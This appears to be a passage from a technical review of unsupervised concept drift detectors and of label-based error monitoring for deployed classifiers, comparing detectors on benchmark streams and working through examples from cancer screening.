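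The remaining seven included the One-Class Drift Detector of Gözüaçık and Can. Lukats and colleagues ran it with ν = 0.5, the scikit-learn default that can cause constant alarms, and tried alarm thresholds from 20% to 50% of points flagged. In 38% of its runs, the detector raised alarms at regular intervals, often at the 20% and 30% thresholds, which Gözüaçık and Can had recommended. Lukats and colleagues discarded those runs, which left no results for the detector on two of the eleven streams. A smaller ν might have done much better, so these results don't show how well one-class detection works in general.

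Only one stream had both known change points and stable periods between them. It consists of 52,848 recordings of insects' wing beats, with five abrupt changes caused by altering the temperature in the trap. The table shows the results for each detector's best setting.

| Detector | What it uses | Changes missed | Average delay (points) | Average gap between false alarms (points) | Mean time ratio |
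|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | An old-or-new classifier | 60% | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | A Bayesian test of each feature | 0% | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | A mixture of Gaussians | 20% | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Clusters | 0% | 220 | 2,328 | 10.6 |
| One-Class Drift Detector | The flag rate | 20% | 340 | 3,348 | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Mean squared differences | 40% | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |
| UDetect | Standard deviations | 20% | 248 | 1,446 | 4.7 |

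The mean time ratio is the average gap between false alarms, divided by the average delay and multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3 had by far the highest ratio even though it missed three of the five changes, because its false alarms were so rare. BNDM found all five and scored a third as much. The ratio is undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would get no score. It was undefined for several detectors on the two artificial streams that Lukats and colleagues added as a check.

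The One-Class Drift Detector's alarms were slow but contained some information. The stable periods averaged about 8,800 points. If the detector had raised alarms at random with the same average gap, the typical delay after a change would have been about 2,700 points instead of 340. But Lukats and colleagues chose the best setting on this same stream, so the detector would probably do worse on a new one.

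On the other ten streams, the detectors had to be judged indirectly, mainly by the accuracy of a classifier that restarted after each alarm. On the insect stream, the best accuracy with each of the seven detectors was between 65.4% and 66.6%, although their best mean time ratios differed by a factor of more than 20. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of alarms and rose with it up to a point. IBDD gave the best accuracy on five streams, partly because it can raise a new alarm immediately, while the other detectors have to collect fresh data first.

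Another measure, lift-per-drift, has the opposite bias because it divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms. Two alarms that add 10 percentage points score 5, while ten alarms that add 20 points score only 2, even if all ten marked real changes.

Lukats and colleagues recommend D3, SPLL or IBDD, depending on which measure matters to the user. The case for IBDD is weak because it did well only on accuracy, which they call a flawed measure. Cerqueira and colleagues try to avoid these problems by counting an alarm as correct only if it comes before a deadline, and by choosing each detector's settings on data sets other than the one used to test it.

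### Rivals that detect nothing

A high accuracy figure can mean little on one of the eleven streams, which contains images of 40 kinds of outdoor object, mostly in order. A rule that always repeats the previous label is right about 90% of the time on this stream, while the best classifier restarted by any of the seven detectors was right 81.2% of the time.

Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Computational Performance of Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, tested two simple baselines, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that never retrained and the same forest retrained at regular intervals. The table compares them with forests that retrained after alarms from two detectors. One detector is the incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of dos Reis and colleagues, applied to a single feature. The other, STUDD, trains a second model to imitate the forest and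 raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse.

| When the forest retrains | Insects | Insects, abrupt changes | Gestures | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84% | 65% | 90% | 61% |
| At regular intervals | 81% | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| After a Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm | 78% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| After a STUDD alarm | 84% | 83% | 90% | 68% |

On the first insect stream, retraining the forest after the five Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms left it worse than never retraining it. STUDD raised no alarms there, so its result equalled that of the forest that never retrained. Neither detector raised an alarm on the gesture data. A data set can't show whether a detector is useful when the forest does this well without retraining.

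The results on the other two streams are more encouraging. On the stream with abrupt changes, retraining after Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms gave 85% accuracy with 34% of the labels, while regular retraining gave 79% with all of them. On forest cover, retraining after alarms gave 85% with half the labels, and regular retraining gave 80% with all of them. This is some of the better evidence that well-timed alarms can beat a fixed schedule, although Werner and colleagues found that all the detectors were very sensitive to their settings.

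Their main interest was running time, which they measured by dividing the total time by the time the program would have taken without the detector. The ratio was 1.09 to 1.27 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and about 2 to 2.5 for STUDD. For a detector called SAND, it reached 20.15 on the forest cover dataset because SAND's classifier was fast and its change detection was slow.

None of the programs finished the largest data set, 4.9 million network records, within an hour. The detectors may not be the reason, because the forest with no detector took 72 minutes on forest cover, a data set about an eighth of the size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test took about 2 milliseconds per point on forest cover. That would not matter to a hospital with a few hundred images a day, but it could matter a lot to someone monitoring network traffic.

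### One-class models in controlled experiments

Hinder and colleagues used small artificial streams to vary one property at a time. Each stream had 750 points, usually with two measurements that changed and three that were noise. The change came at random between the 100th and the 650th point. They ran each experiment 500 times and measured how well a detector's score separated windows with a change from windows without one.

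Every detector got worse with more noise measurements, and when the stream switched back and forth between two distributions several times. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests performed close to chance when only the correlation between measurements changed. The detectors that did best examined a whole block of data at once, or searched for the most likely moment of change instead of always splitting the data in the middle.

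Hinder and colleagues also tested the one-class SVM, other outlier detectors and density estimates. They fitted each model to the first 100 points and used its scores for later points to measure change. The models did so badly that the researchers made the changes four times as strong as in the other experiments. They advise against using such methods to monitor a system.

Their explanation is that a model's fit to the data can stay the same while the data change. The screening van was an example, because the new mix of women did not change the flag rate. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on outlier scores alone. But 100 training points are few for five measurements, and the results do not show how a one-class boundary would perform on a neural network's features with a larger training set.

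Hinder and colleagues give a similar warning about monitoring a classifier's errors. Their warning is compatible with Podkopaev and Ramdas because what to monitor depends on the purpose. A water company looking for leaks wants to know about any unusual change in pressure, whether or not it makes a classifier less accurate. An operator who wants to know if a model still works has a good reason to measure its errors.

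### Tracking errors on labelled data

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needs some correct labels after deployment, although they may arrive late or in batches. The operator first measures the model's error rate on held-out data and computes an upper bound on the true rate. As new labels arrive, the operator updates a lower bound on the error rate in deployment. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen.

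For the classifier with a 12.7% error rate, 1,000 held-out points give an upper bound of 15.2%, about 2.5 percentage points higher. If the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound passes 20.2%. If the true error rate has risen to 26.0%, it takes a few hundred labels to bring the lower bound within the required 6 points or so of that rate. If the true error rate has fallen to 8.7%, the alarm will probably never sound, however clearly the inputs have changed.

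The lower bound stays valid at every moment, so the operator can check it after each new label. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, there is at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, meaning an alarm when the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance. The guarantee requires independent points and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, but the distribution can keep drifting.

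The labelled cases must also be representative. If doctors follow up only the women whom the model recalls, the labelled cases will include none of the cancers that the model missed.

When the distribution can drift, the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so it takes longer to detect a failure that starts later. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and 30% afterwards, and the tolerance is a 5-point increase. Even if the operator knows every error rate exactly, the average passes 15% only after another 3,333 cases. If the failure starts after 1,000 cases, the average passes 15% after another 333.

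Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that, like e-detectors, starts a new test at every point. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ points. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay depends inversely on the increase in loss. Smaller increases therefore take longer to detect, though they also do less harm per case.

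When an outcome is rare, the overall error rate is the wrong measure of whether a model is failing. Screening found cancer at about eight in every thousand of the Scottish visits. If a model starts to miss 40% of such cancers instead of 15%, its error rate over all women rises by only 0.2 percentage points, far below any sensible tolerance. The operator could instead track the share of cancers missed, but finding 100 cancers means screening about 12,500 women. At 1,000 women a month, that takes more than a year, plus the time needed to establish who had cancer.

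### Making a few labels go further

An operator may have labels for 50 images a week and none for the other thousand. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both groups. A second model, or the deployed model itself, guesses the missing labels, and the real labels correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

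error on unlabelled data by guessed labels + error on labelled data by real labels − error on labelled data by guessed labels.

Suppose the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled images is 8% when measured with guessed labels. On the 50 labelled images, the model makes 7 mistakes (14%) according to the real labels, but only 5 (10%) according to guessed labels. The guessed labels therefore understate the error rate by 4 percentage points, and adding these to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12%.

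This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution. Good guesses make it more precise. With a true error rate of 12%, an estimate from 50 labels alone has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If only 4% of images have real and guessed labels that disagree about whether the model was wrong, adding 1,000 unlabelled images reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points. If 30% do, it rises to nearly 8. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both terms that use guessed labels by an adjustable number, which can fall to zero when the guesses are poor.

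They combine this estimate with the kind of bounds Podkopaev and Ramdas use, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the guesses. In tests on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, they report more accurate and timely monitoring than with existing methods that use only labelled or only unlabelled data. The method needs a few real labels in every round.

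Some methods try to estimate accuracy without new labels. They assume that the model is still calibrated after deployment, meaning that when it is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time. If that holds, the model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to check and that the methods usually need many samples.

A change in the labelling rule breaks the assumption without changing the inputs. When the screening programme in the earlier example lowered its recall threshold, the old model got 20% of cases wrong, but its confidence would have stayed the same because the images had not changed. If its confidence had been 100% in every case, its estimated accuracy would still have been 100%.
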